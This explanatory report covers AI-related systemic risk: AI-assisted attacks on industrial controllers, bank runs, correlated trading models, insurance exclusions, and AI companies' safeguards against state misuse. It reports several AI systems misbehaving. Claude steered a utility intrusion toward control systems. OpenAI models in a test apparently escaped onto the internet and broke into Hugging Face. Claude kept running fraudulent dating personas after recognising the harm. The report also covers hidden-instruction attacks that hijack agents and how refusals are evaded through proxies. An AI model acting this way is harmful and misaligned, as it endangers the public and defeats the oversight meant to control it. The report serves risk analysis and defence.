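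Brian Proctor, who runs the security-testing company Frenos, told Greig that reconnaissance is the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". He also said that most owners of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure, because an outside supplier created it. If so, a warning addressed to owners will not reach many of the people who need to act on it.

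### What models have done to industrial devices in tests

Forescout, a security company, tested how much of an expert's work Claude could do in attacking controllers made by WAGO, a German manufacturer. Its researchers had a working attack on one WAGO model and wanted to adapt it to a similar one. They gave Claude that attack, a copy of the second controller's software, some analysis tools and a real device to practise on.

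Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the device but could not take control of it. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the right part of the software and steered it away from dead ends. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in fees. Once Claude had control, it needed only 12 minutes to make the device send two kinds of harmless signal, which fits Proctor's remark about how little effort the second half takes. But when the researchers tried to extend the attack, one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the controller.

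Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Forescout accepts that the researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. At the same rate, adapting the attack to 50 devices would cost about $27,000 in fees, which a state could afford, but it would also take more than 400 hours of work with a specialist on hand. Specialists are scarce, and that would limit a state unless it had a model that needed no help.

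The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how AI models perform without human guidance. Its "Cooling Tower" exercise is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed the exercise, but AISI noted that it got stuck on sections with ordinary office technology, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

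The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. Suppose that defenders had a one-in-five chance of stopping the attack at each of the seven steps. A success rate of 30 per cent would then fall to

0.3 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. On the other hand, both tests used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

Defenders can use AI for the same kind of exercise. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This took three hours instead of weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

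### From a break-in to lasting damage

An attacker who breaks into a utility's office network still needs several more steps to reach its pumps. In January 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Without being asked to look for industrial systems, Claude identified a page for managing them and recommended it as a priority target. Two rounds of password guessing failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data. Dragos, an industrial-security company that investigated, found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos worries that AI will point out such systems to attackers who weren't looking for them.

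If the guesses had worked, the attacker would still have had to learn what each valve does and which changes would cause harm. Many plants also have protections that no network command can override, such as a valve that opens by itself when pressure gets too high. Stored water gives staff time too. A town with twelve hours' supply in its tank may not notice if the pumps stop for four hours.

To do lasting damage, an attacker usually has to break equipment that takes months to replace, which often requires defeating a safety system as well as a controller. Forescout's researchers showed how an attacker might do this to a movable bridge, but the work took a lot of expertise and effort. An attacker who only switches equipment off does less harm. In December 2015 hackers, whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military officers, cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.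 Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

Manual operation helps only if staff know that something is wrong. In July 2026 the FBI and CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered controllers' programs so that a system could become unsafe while operators saw normal displays, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At a water plant, that could hide a dangerous level of a treatment chemical. A plant can guard against this by testing its water with instruments not connected to the controllers.

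The most serious reported shutdown of that summer was in Britain. According to The Telegraph, hackers backed by Iran broke into a power plant, which then closed for four days without affecting the country's wider supply. Sabin notes that the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown, so it is hard to judge how much damage the hackers could have done.

### Does AI advise operators or act for them?

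The second exposure grows as operators bring AI into their own work. In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than methods of checking it are maturing. Good figures are hard to find, partly because staff use some AI without approval or records, which the review calls shadow AI. For example, a survey of a company's systems will not count an engineer who pastes a fault message into a public chatbot.

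*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that presents information for a person to act on from AI that makes a decision and carries it out. Much of the known use in sensitive places is of the first kind. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, staff use a generative AI tool to search technical documents. The US health department reports that 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to patients' records in 2024, for example to flag people whose condition might worsen. Many of these hospital systems are older and narrower than foundation models, so a fault in a chatbot's model would not affect them.

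Transport has gone further in letting AI act. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights in much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and so many requests came in that a backlog built up. Waymo suspended the service. The staff could presumably have handled the same number of requests over a month, but the power cut affected many cars at once, and their requests overwhelmed the people who were supposed to be the fallback.

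Bad advice from an AI system can also do damage. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident reports and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired employee accepts it. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other tools reuse the false information, which makes the fault harder to find. The attacker never breaks into the grid's controls, and the supplier and the grid operator may each think the other is responsible for the repair.

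Reed and colleagues warn that people may end up approving whatever an AI suggests without checking it. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year and ten are dangerous. An alert operator might catch nine of them, but one who has come to trust the assistant might catch only three and let seven through. If twenty grid companies use the same assistant with the same corrupted manual, they could all get the same bad advice during the same storm.

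In December 2025 the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia and several allies published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advised operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for the AI's failure and not let language models make safety decisions. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach called bounded deployment, in which the AI gets only the access it needs, a person approves risky actions, and staff can undo what the AI does.

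### How similar models could sell together

Financial supervisors have thought about shared failure for longer than most regulators, because one bank's collapse can quickly endanger others. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Its scientific advisers published a report on AI in 2025, which Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two colleagues summarise in *AI and Systemic Risk*. One concern in the report is that many investors will use similar models, hold similar assets and react to news in the same way.

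Suppose ten funds own the same shares, and each will sell if the price falls far enough. Each fund's sale pushes the price down by another 0.6 percentage points. If all ten use a model that sells after a 5 per cent fall, a 5 per cent fall makes them all sell, and the total fall is

5 + 10 × 0.6 = 11 per cent

If the funds instead have different limits, at 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 14 per cent, only the first one sells. The price is then down 5.6 per cent, too little to trigger the second fund, so the selling stops.

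Here too, different limits help only when the market can absorb each sale before the next limit is reached. If each sale moves the price by 1.2 points, the first sale takes the fall from 5 to 6.2 per cent and triggers the second fund, whose sale triggers the third. All ten funds sell, and the price ends up 17 per cent down.

Something similar happened in markets long before language models existed. In the 1980s many large American investors used "portfolio insurance", a set of rules for selling as prices fell. These sales contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. Exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall.

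AI could add two risks to the old problem. Models learn from past data, so they may all perform badly in an unprecedented event, which is also when prices are most fragile. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine warn that this could lead firms to take too much risk beforehand. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely, without being told to.

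Hansen and Lee found that language models copied the crowd less than finance professionals did, which is some evidence against this risk. But the models in their study chose one after another. Funds that run the same model on the same news can sell at the same moment without copying each other.

### False information and faster bank runs

A bank is vulnerable to a run because its customers can withdraw their money at any time, while much of that money is tied up in loans and bonds that last for years. Even a sound bank can fail if enough people believe it will, since those who wait may find the cash gone. False information about a bank can therefore cause it to fail.

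Cecchetti and Lumsdaine point to false information and speed. A hostile state could use AI to produce forged documents, fake recordings of a bank's chief executive and thousands of worried posts. A chatbot might also repeat a rumour it found online, as several did with Russian claims in the audits described earlier. An agent that manages someone's savings might read the rumour and move the money before the saver woke up.

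Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and can raise $20 billion in cash within a day. If customers withdraw 1 per cent of the original deposits every hour, the cash lasts 20 hours, so the central bank has a night to arrange a loan. At 5 per cent an hour, the cash lasts four hours. Officials prefer to rescue or close a failing bank over a weekend, but in a run that fast they would not have time to wait for one.

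Bank runs have already become fast without much help from AI. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and they tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. They had phones, online banking and group chats, and they had good reason to worry because the bank had lost heavily on its bonds. It is therefore hard to say how much faster AI would make a run. A run based on a false rumour about a healthy bank is also easier to stop, because the bank can publish its figures and the central bank can lend to it.

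### Many banks and few suppliers

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, reviewed AI in finance in November 2024. It named dependence on a few suppliers as one of four main weaknesses, along with similar behaviour in markets, cyberattacks and poorly understood models or data. The ESRB's advisers also worry about this dependence, partly because a bank may have no ready substitute for its AI provider.

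In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms' conduct, three-quarters of the firms that replied were already using AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. The three most frequently named cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of all mentions of cloud providers, and the top three model providers accounted for 44 per cent of mentions of model providers. These shares don't show how much important work depended on each supplier.

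In the same survey, 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Most firms had not yet tried agents, so the fully autonomous share has probably risen since. In 2026 the FCA's Mills Review, which Reed and colleagues discuss, warned that agents could make decisions for which the regulator could hold no person responsible. A bank manager can't explain a decision that depended on a model if the model's maker keeps its workings secret, and the maker may not know that the bank uses the model for lending.

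Cecchetti and Lumsdaine propose that AI providers and users bear part of any losses they cause, that firms label products that rely on AI, and that supervisors review circuit breakers and banks' cash and capital requirements. More cash would help a bank meet withdrawals in a run, but it would not restore fraud checks that had stopped because a supplier was down. Some countries have begun to write rules for critical suppliers to address that risk.

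### What an AI stress test would have to measure

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive an imagined shock, such as a deep recession. In January 2026 the British House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run tests based on an AI-driven shock. These would measure what happens to banks when models fail or behave alike, whereas AISI's exercises measure what a model can do to a network.

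Testing each bank separately would miss much of the danger. Suppose ten banks use the same AI supplier for fraud checks, and each tells the supervisor that it would switch to the same second supplier. Each plan looks sound by itself, but if the second supplier has spare capacity for only three banks, seven plans will fail if all ten banks switch at once. A useful test would have to check whether all the banks could carry out their plans at the same time. It would also have to cover plans to raise cash by selling assets such as bonds, because there may be too few buyers if many banks sell together.

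A test also needs to measure what the models would do. A supervisor could give the firms' actual trading models the same false news story or the same sudden fall in prices and record how many sold. This would reveal more than a questionnaire, because the firms may not know how their models would react. But models change often, so a result from March could be out of date by June.

### How well each service can fall back

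How serious a joint failure becomes depends largely on what people can do without the failed system. Services differ a great deal in this.

| Service | Main fallback | What could exhaust it |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Manual operation and stored water | Too few trained staff for all the affected sites |
| Electricity | Reserve power plants and manual switching | Several plants or substations lost together |
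| Hospitals | Paper records and transfers to other hospitals | Neighbouring hospitals that are full or have the same fault |
| Transport | Stopping vehicles safely | A long stoppage, since stopping protects people but ends the service |
| Banks | Loans from the central bank | A technical failure that money can't repair |

Electricity has less slack than water because supply and demand must match from moment to moment. Grid companies therefore pay for reserve plants that can take over when one fails, which is one likely reason the loss of a single plant for four days had little effect in Britain. Reserves are usually sized for the loss of one or two large plants, so an attack on ten plants with the same controller could remove more capacity than the reserves can replace.

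Banks have the strongest fallback against panic but are poorly protected against shared outages. As lender of last resort, a central bank lends to sound banks when nobody else will, and it cannot run out of its own currency. This works well against a run that starts with a false rumour. Emergency lending doesn't help a customer whose card fails because a data centre is down, though, and few shops could go back to cash for long.

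Water utilities, by contrast, can often bypass technical failures by hand, but they have few people to do it. Suppose 40 small towns share a contractor with five technicians, each of whom can visit two sites a day. If one town's controller fails, help arrives the same day, but if all 40 fail together, the last town waits four days, and its tank may hold only enough water for one. The New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation quickly, but a utility that hands more of its daily work to AI may keep fewer people who know how to do that. Dependence on AI would then make the town more vulnerable to an ordinary attack on its pumps, unless the utility keeps enough staff and has them practise running the plant by hand.

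## How could several incidents combine into a crisis?

Several incidents can do more harm together than they would separately. Planners usually size much of a country's emergency capacity for one or two failures at a time and assume that everything else will keep running. For example, five technicians can look after 40 towns' pumps for years if the pumps fail on different days, but they can't keep up if many fail at once.

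### Why the harm can exceed the sum

Incidents can combine into a crisis partly because services depend on one another. According to a 2018 federal study of catastrophic power cuts, described in Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026), a hospital with priority for electricity might still be unable to function if its water and sewage systems were down. According to the study, planners also know too little about how long each service can run without power.

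Suppose a storm cuts the power in one district. Repair crews coordinate by phone and need six hours, and the phone masts have batteries for eight, so the phones keep working. But if a fault in the power company's scheduling agent slows the crews, the repair becomes a ten-hour job. The batteries run out after eight hours, with two hours of work left. Without phones the crews work a third as fast, so the remaining work takes six hours, and power returns after 14. The fault adds eight hours to the outage instead of four because the phones fail before the repair is finished.

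In December 2023, hackers disabled Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator with about 24 million customers. Some air-raid sirens and card terminals that relied on its network also stopped working.

Responders also run short faster than the number of incidents suggests. If a team can finish an average of *c* incidents a month, and *a* new ones reach it at random times, a simple queueing model puts the average time until a victim's incident is over at

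1 / (*c* − *a*) months

A team that can handle ten incidents a month takes about six days to resolve each one when five arrive a month, and about a month when nine arrive. Victims then wait five times as long, although the workload has less than doubled. If more than ten arrive a month, the backlog keeps growing.

Responders under this pressure can lose evidence. Federal guidance from 2022, which Skinner also describes, warned that the first 48 hours of a cyber incident could bring confusion, communications failures and lost forensic evidence. Staff who wipe a server to get a hospital running again may erase the only record of who broke in.

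That makes it harder to tell an accident from an attack. During the November 2026 outages, somebody also stole data on JPMorgan customers, so real crime and apparent accidents were in the news together. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked for briefings because it was unclear whether "some malignant activity" was involved. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, claimed without evidence that foreign adversaries were responsible and urged Americans to keep cash on hand. If enough people follow such advice, a technical fault at one bank can start a run on several healthy ones.

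Repairs can make things worse, as some hurried patches did in November. If each urgent repair causes an average of *r* new faults that also need urgent repair, one original fault leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − *r*) faults, including the original. The total is 1.25 when *r* is 0.2 and 5 when *r* is 0.8. When *r* reaches 1, the average total has no limit, as with contagion between agents.

### Tight coupling

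The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why small faults become disasters in some organisations but not in others. He compared systems by the complexity of their interactions and the tightness of their coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. Coupling is tight when steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and no easy substitutes. A university is complex, but its coupling is loose because a class can meet next week if the lecturer falls ill. A nuclear reactor is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal" because no design can prevent all of them.

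Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. They had minutes to understand a combination of faults that nobody had trained them for.

AI agents can tighten coupling by removing delays that give people time to notice mistakes. If a clerk pays invoices the next morning, the company has a night to catch an error. It loses that time if an agent pays in seconds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run electricity grid causes a widespread blackout.

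Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, because complex faults require people on the spot who are free to experiment, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow one plan immediately. Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have few disasters, which they attributed to training, spare staff and a habit of reporting small errors. The theory is also hard to test, since almost any system looks tightly coupled after it has failed. It is still useful to operators, who can loosen the coupling by adding a delay or a manual step where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

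### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system pursues a badly chosen goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

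Several incidents could combine into a crisis if they use up a sector's reserves faster than it can rebuild them. For example, a sector might start with 100 units of staff time, money and spare parts. Each incident uses 20, and the sector rebuilds 10 before the next. After the sixth incident it has 30 left. At the start, the sector could have handled an incident that needed 40 units, but now it cannot.

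Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and unemployment. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, distrust blocks a joint response and regional conflicts become wars. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

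The paper gives no probabilities and leaves open how to find the point of no return. Its argument is more persuasive about national crises, which would take much less to cause than the end of civilisation. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on the paper to argue that debates about AI safety need to consider more ways a threat could arise. Kasirzadeh proposes monitors in each sector that share what they see, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Without shared information, a water regulator and a bank regulator could each see a manageable problem while both sectors were using up the same responders.

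### A flaw in an agent during a naval standoff

Imagine two rival powers whose warships face each other in a disputed strait. In one country, 4,000 organisations, including ports and hospitals, use the same commercial AI agent to handle orders and staff schedules.

The rival's spies find a flaw in the agent and plant hidden instructions that make it copy shipping records. Attackers have already done each part of this somewhere. State-linked groups have stolen data through suppliers, and TeamPCP corrupted LiteLLM. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got onto the internet during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. But nobody has publicly shown that a state has used a flaw in an agent to spy on thousands of customers.

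Then the supplier updates its product, and the hidden instructions misfire. Agents at 600 organisations overwrite schedules and cancel orders. Malware sometimes misfires, as the LiteLLM code did when it crashed the computers it was meant to steal from. Tests have shown that planted text can hijack every leading model tried. Simultaneous damage at hundreds of organisations is conjecture, and differences in what customers let their agents do would probably reduce the harm.

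Customers switch the agent off and return to phones and paper. Ports release containers slowly, and hospitals 200 miles away run low on supplies. Single services have struggled like this before, such as when requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote staff. But disruption from an AI failure has not yet spread across several essential services that depend on one another.

That evening the supplier releases a fix after an hour of testing, and it breaks the pharmacy software at some hospitals. An unrelated router fault stops the trains. Both kinds of failure have happened before, but the scenario in which they happen on the same day as a military standoff is hypothetical.

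Officials must now decide whether the failures are sabotage. Suppose they put the chance of deliberate sabotage at 2 per cent in an ordinary week and 30 per cent during a standoff, and think failures like these are three times as likely if the rival is attacking. The same evidence would then raise their estimate to about 6 per cent in an ordinary week and 56 per cent during a standoff. If they concluded that the rival was attacking, they would be right about who broke in but wrong about the purpose, and wrong to blame the rival for the trains.

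Such misreadings have happened before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Officials now have a further reason to assume the worst. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) quotes the agency director's January 2024 testimony to Congress that Chinese hackers were entering critical infrastructure to prepare for destructive attacks in a major crisis. Officials who find an intrusion may not be able to tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage, because the two can look the same.

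In the last step, the government retaliates by disabling the rival's port computers. The rival believes it has only been spying, so it sees an unprovoked attack. This sequence is conjecture, and in 1998 the United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the teenagers' intrusions.

### Why multiplying the steps misleads

People often judge such a story by giving each step a probability and multiplying. The steps might be a widely exploited flaw, a misfire, a shortage of responders and a misreading by officials. If each happened in 9.5 per cent of years and they were independent, all four would occur in the same year in 0.095⁴ of years, or about one in 12,000.

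But a confrontation makes all four more likely. Spies take more risks, responders are already busy and officials expect an attack. Let one year in ten bring a confrontation, with a 50 per cent chance of each step, against 5 per cent in other years. Each step still happens in 9.5 per cent of years overall, but the chance of all four is

0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0063

or about one year in 160, which is 77 times as often.

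Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the four probabilities are about 9.5, 29, 46 and 50 per cent. They rise because each step that occurs is evidence that the year is one of confrontation.

Dependence can also lower the risk, for instance if a frightening first day makes leaders more careful. A detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is, although each added detail can only make it less likely. A low probability for this one story is weak evidence about the overall chance of a crisis, because incidents could combine in many other ways.

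### What officials did in exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, "Robot Insurgency", at RAND, an American research organisation. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and struck vehicles, robots, water and power, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

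The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a coalition, and if AI agents were, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They judged that they couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

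Players in every run also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they doubted that the government knew which ones they were or could switch them off. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. The US government has since announced such a channel for AI incidents.

Attribution predictably dominated the first turn, since the designers withheld the attacker's identity. The conflict between the possible responses is a more useful finding, because it would arise in any crisis where officials had to act before they knew who was responsible. A game cannot show how likely the kind of attack it simulates is.

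Other exercises have used scenarios closer to today's commercial products. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals exploiting one government-backed model at scale. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 for an exercise set in a 2027 Indo-Pacific crisis, with an adversary whose AI adapted its attacks faster than people could respond.

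Brandon Pugh, who advises the Army Secretary on cyber matters, told reporters after the exercise that a conflict might justify "a different risk appetite" about how far humans stay involved, Breaking Defense reported. Faster automated defence may be necessary, but it makes systems react to one another more quickly when officials most need time to find out who attacked. The Army held the exercise to speed up its adoption of AI agents, so the scenario may have favoured the conclusion that faster automation is needed.

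### The $3.5 trillion scenario

In 2023 the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated the headline loss from an attack on a major payments system at $3.5 trillion of world output over five years. The scenario assumes a highly sophisticated attack on several financial firms at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. Infosecurity Magazine gives a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme.

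The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the researchers put the chance of such an attack at about 3.3 per cent, or once in 30 years. If that is the annual chance and the years are independent, the chance within a decade is 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or 29 per cent. The British government has also studied attacks on the financial system and found a catastrophic one unlikely.

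The estimated loss of $3.5 trillion over five years is less than 1 per cent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion a year, but that total can hide severe harm in a few countries. The estimate comes from a hypothetical attack that did not depend on AI, so it indicates how much a payments failure could cost but doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk.

### The American plan for a "black" incident

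*US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews, November 2026) describes a US draft plan from December 2024 for the most severe cyber incidents. The draft would update a framework from 2016. It grades incidents from level zero (white) to level five (black), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. In a major incident, the FBI would pursue the attackers, CISA would help the victims, and a temporary group of federal agencies would coordinate the work.

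The draft allows for combined incidents by defining a significant cyber incident as one incident, or a group of related ones, likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country. This definition could be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody may know whether a bank failure and a rail failure are related.

CISA says the plan is not a step-by-step procedure, is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, and covers only the cyber part of an incident. Other plans cover effects such as flooded streets or empty pharmacies. The government normally does not take part in a private victim's recovery. The RAND players wanted a much more specific plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, which this draft doesn't provide.

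### Why insurers are excluding AI

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The paper cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Many older policies cover AI only because they don't mention it. The new standard clauses exclude injury, property damage or harm from published material when generative AI causes it. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because someone accused it of using AI.

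Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could not afford one AI provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". For example, an insurer might sell 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the policies depend on one shared model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs about 70 times as much money on hand.

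Insurers also can't see which models a client uses or how well it controls them, so they can't charge careless clients more. And they point to an almost elevenfold increase in lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. Most of these lawsuits are about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so the exclusions don't mainly reflect insurers' views on foreign attacks.

Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, a large American insurer, has said it has no current plans to use its own. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, but also thinks that some will charge extra for AI risks instead of refusing them. A few insurers already sell AI cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Separate cyber policies still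 cover many breaches that involve AI, though that market is small. Insurers collected about $9.2 billion in cyber premiums in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023).

Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A hospital might have to wait for its insurance payout while lawyers argued over whether a government was behind the damage. Firms that can't insure their AI agents may also use fewer of them, which would slow the growth of dependence on the same systems.

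### The case against a crisis

Hackers have attacked governments, banks, pipelines and power grids for decades, but have rarely disrupted a whole country for long. After a cyberattack, the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar restored its services in little more than a week, despite the war. Since its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia has had strong reasons to cripple Ukraine by any means, but its missiles and drones have done far more lasting damage to the power grid than its hackers have.

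The record is reassuring but short. This calculation assumes that there has been no lasting national breakdown in the roughly 20 years since the attacks on Estonia in 2007. If the chance of one were 14 per cent a year, 20 years without one would be very unlikely (0.86²⁰, or 5 per cent). If the chance were 5 per cent a year, the probability of 20 years without one would be 36 per cent. The record therefore can't rule out an annual chance of 5 per cent, and most of those years came before capable AI agents.

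Operators also improvise in ways that formal models leave out. After NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its network using one surviving server in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it. Maersk was lucky, but people who know a system well often find a way around a failure.

Governments have reasons to hold back. A state that uses a hidden foothold for sabotage usually loses it for spying and invites retaliation. It may also hurt itself, as Russia did when NotPetya reached Rosneft. A country whose banks and exporters depend on the same models or cloud hosts as its enemy's would have to expect similar damage. This restraint is strongest in peacetime, because a government that expected war within days would have less reason to protect its footholds. One already under heavy sanctions would also have less trade to lose.

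Deterrence works on a government that is deciding whether to attack. It can't prevent a spying operation that goes wrong, a bad repair or a test that escapes onto the internet, as an OpenAI test did in July. In the standoff described above, neither government had decided to harm the other until one of them retaliated.

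## Can AI companies keep state actors off their models?

AI companies can make it slower and more expensive for a hostile state to use their models, but none has shown that it can keep one out. They check who is buying, block some countries, train models to refuse harmful requests, look for misuse, ban accounts and share what they find. Determined users have found ways around most of these controls. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic, and other companies' controls may be better or worse.

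### Identity checks and blocked countries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. If an account seems to operate from one of these countries or to resell access, the company can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check. A customer who shows no such signs may never face it.

Users barred from a model usually get around the ban by buying access from a reseller. According to Anthropic, proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, then pass on requests from people who could not open an account, and these requests can appear to come from a permitted country. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, built its own proxy service through a shell company with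 no obvious link to it and sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

State institutions also gain access. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. The company could verify every customer's identity before granting access, as banks do. That would stop many people who use false names, but not a front company with genuine documents, and it would inconvenience many honest customers.

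### What a refusal can stop

Refusals have stopped some attempts. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to a rival American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model Anthropic was still selling, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

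A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the harm in what it can see, which may be one innocent-looking conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning identified the harm but it continued. This was fraud rather than espionage, but spies can hide their purpose in the same way, as the group behind the 2025 Chinese campaign did.

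Stricter refusals would catch more of these cases, but would also turn away novelists and security staff with legitimate requests.

### Watching for misuse

A company can look across many accounts and find patterns that its model can't detect in a single conversation. Heavy traffic makes this easiest. Alibaba's operators sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day at their peak from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot was harder to spot when it relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, because its 5,380 accounts averaged only five or six requests a day each. Anthropic therefore uses metadata to link accounts to one another and to an organisation. A small espionage team might need only a few accounts, which would give Anthropic little to link.

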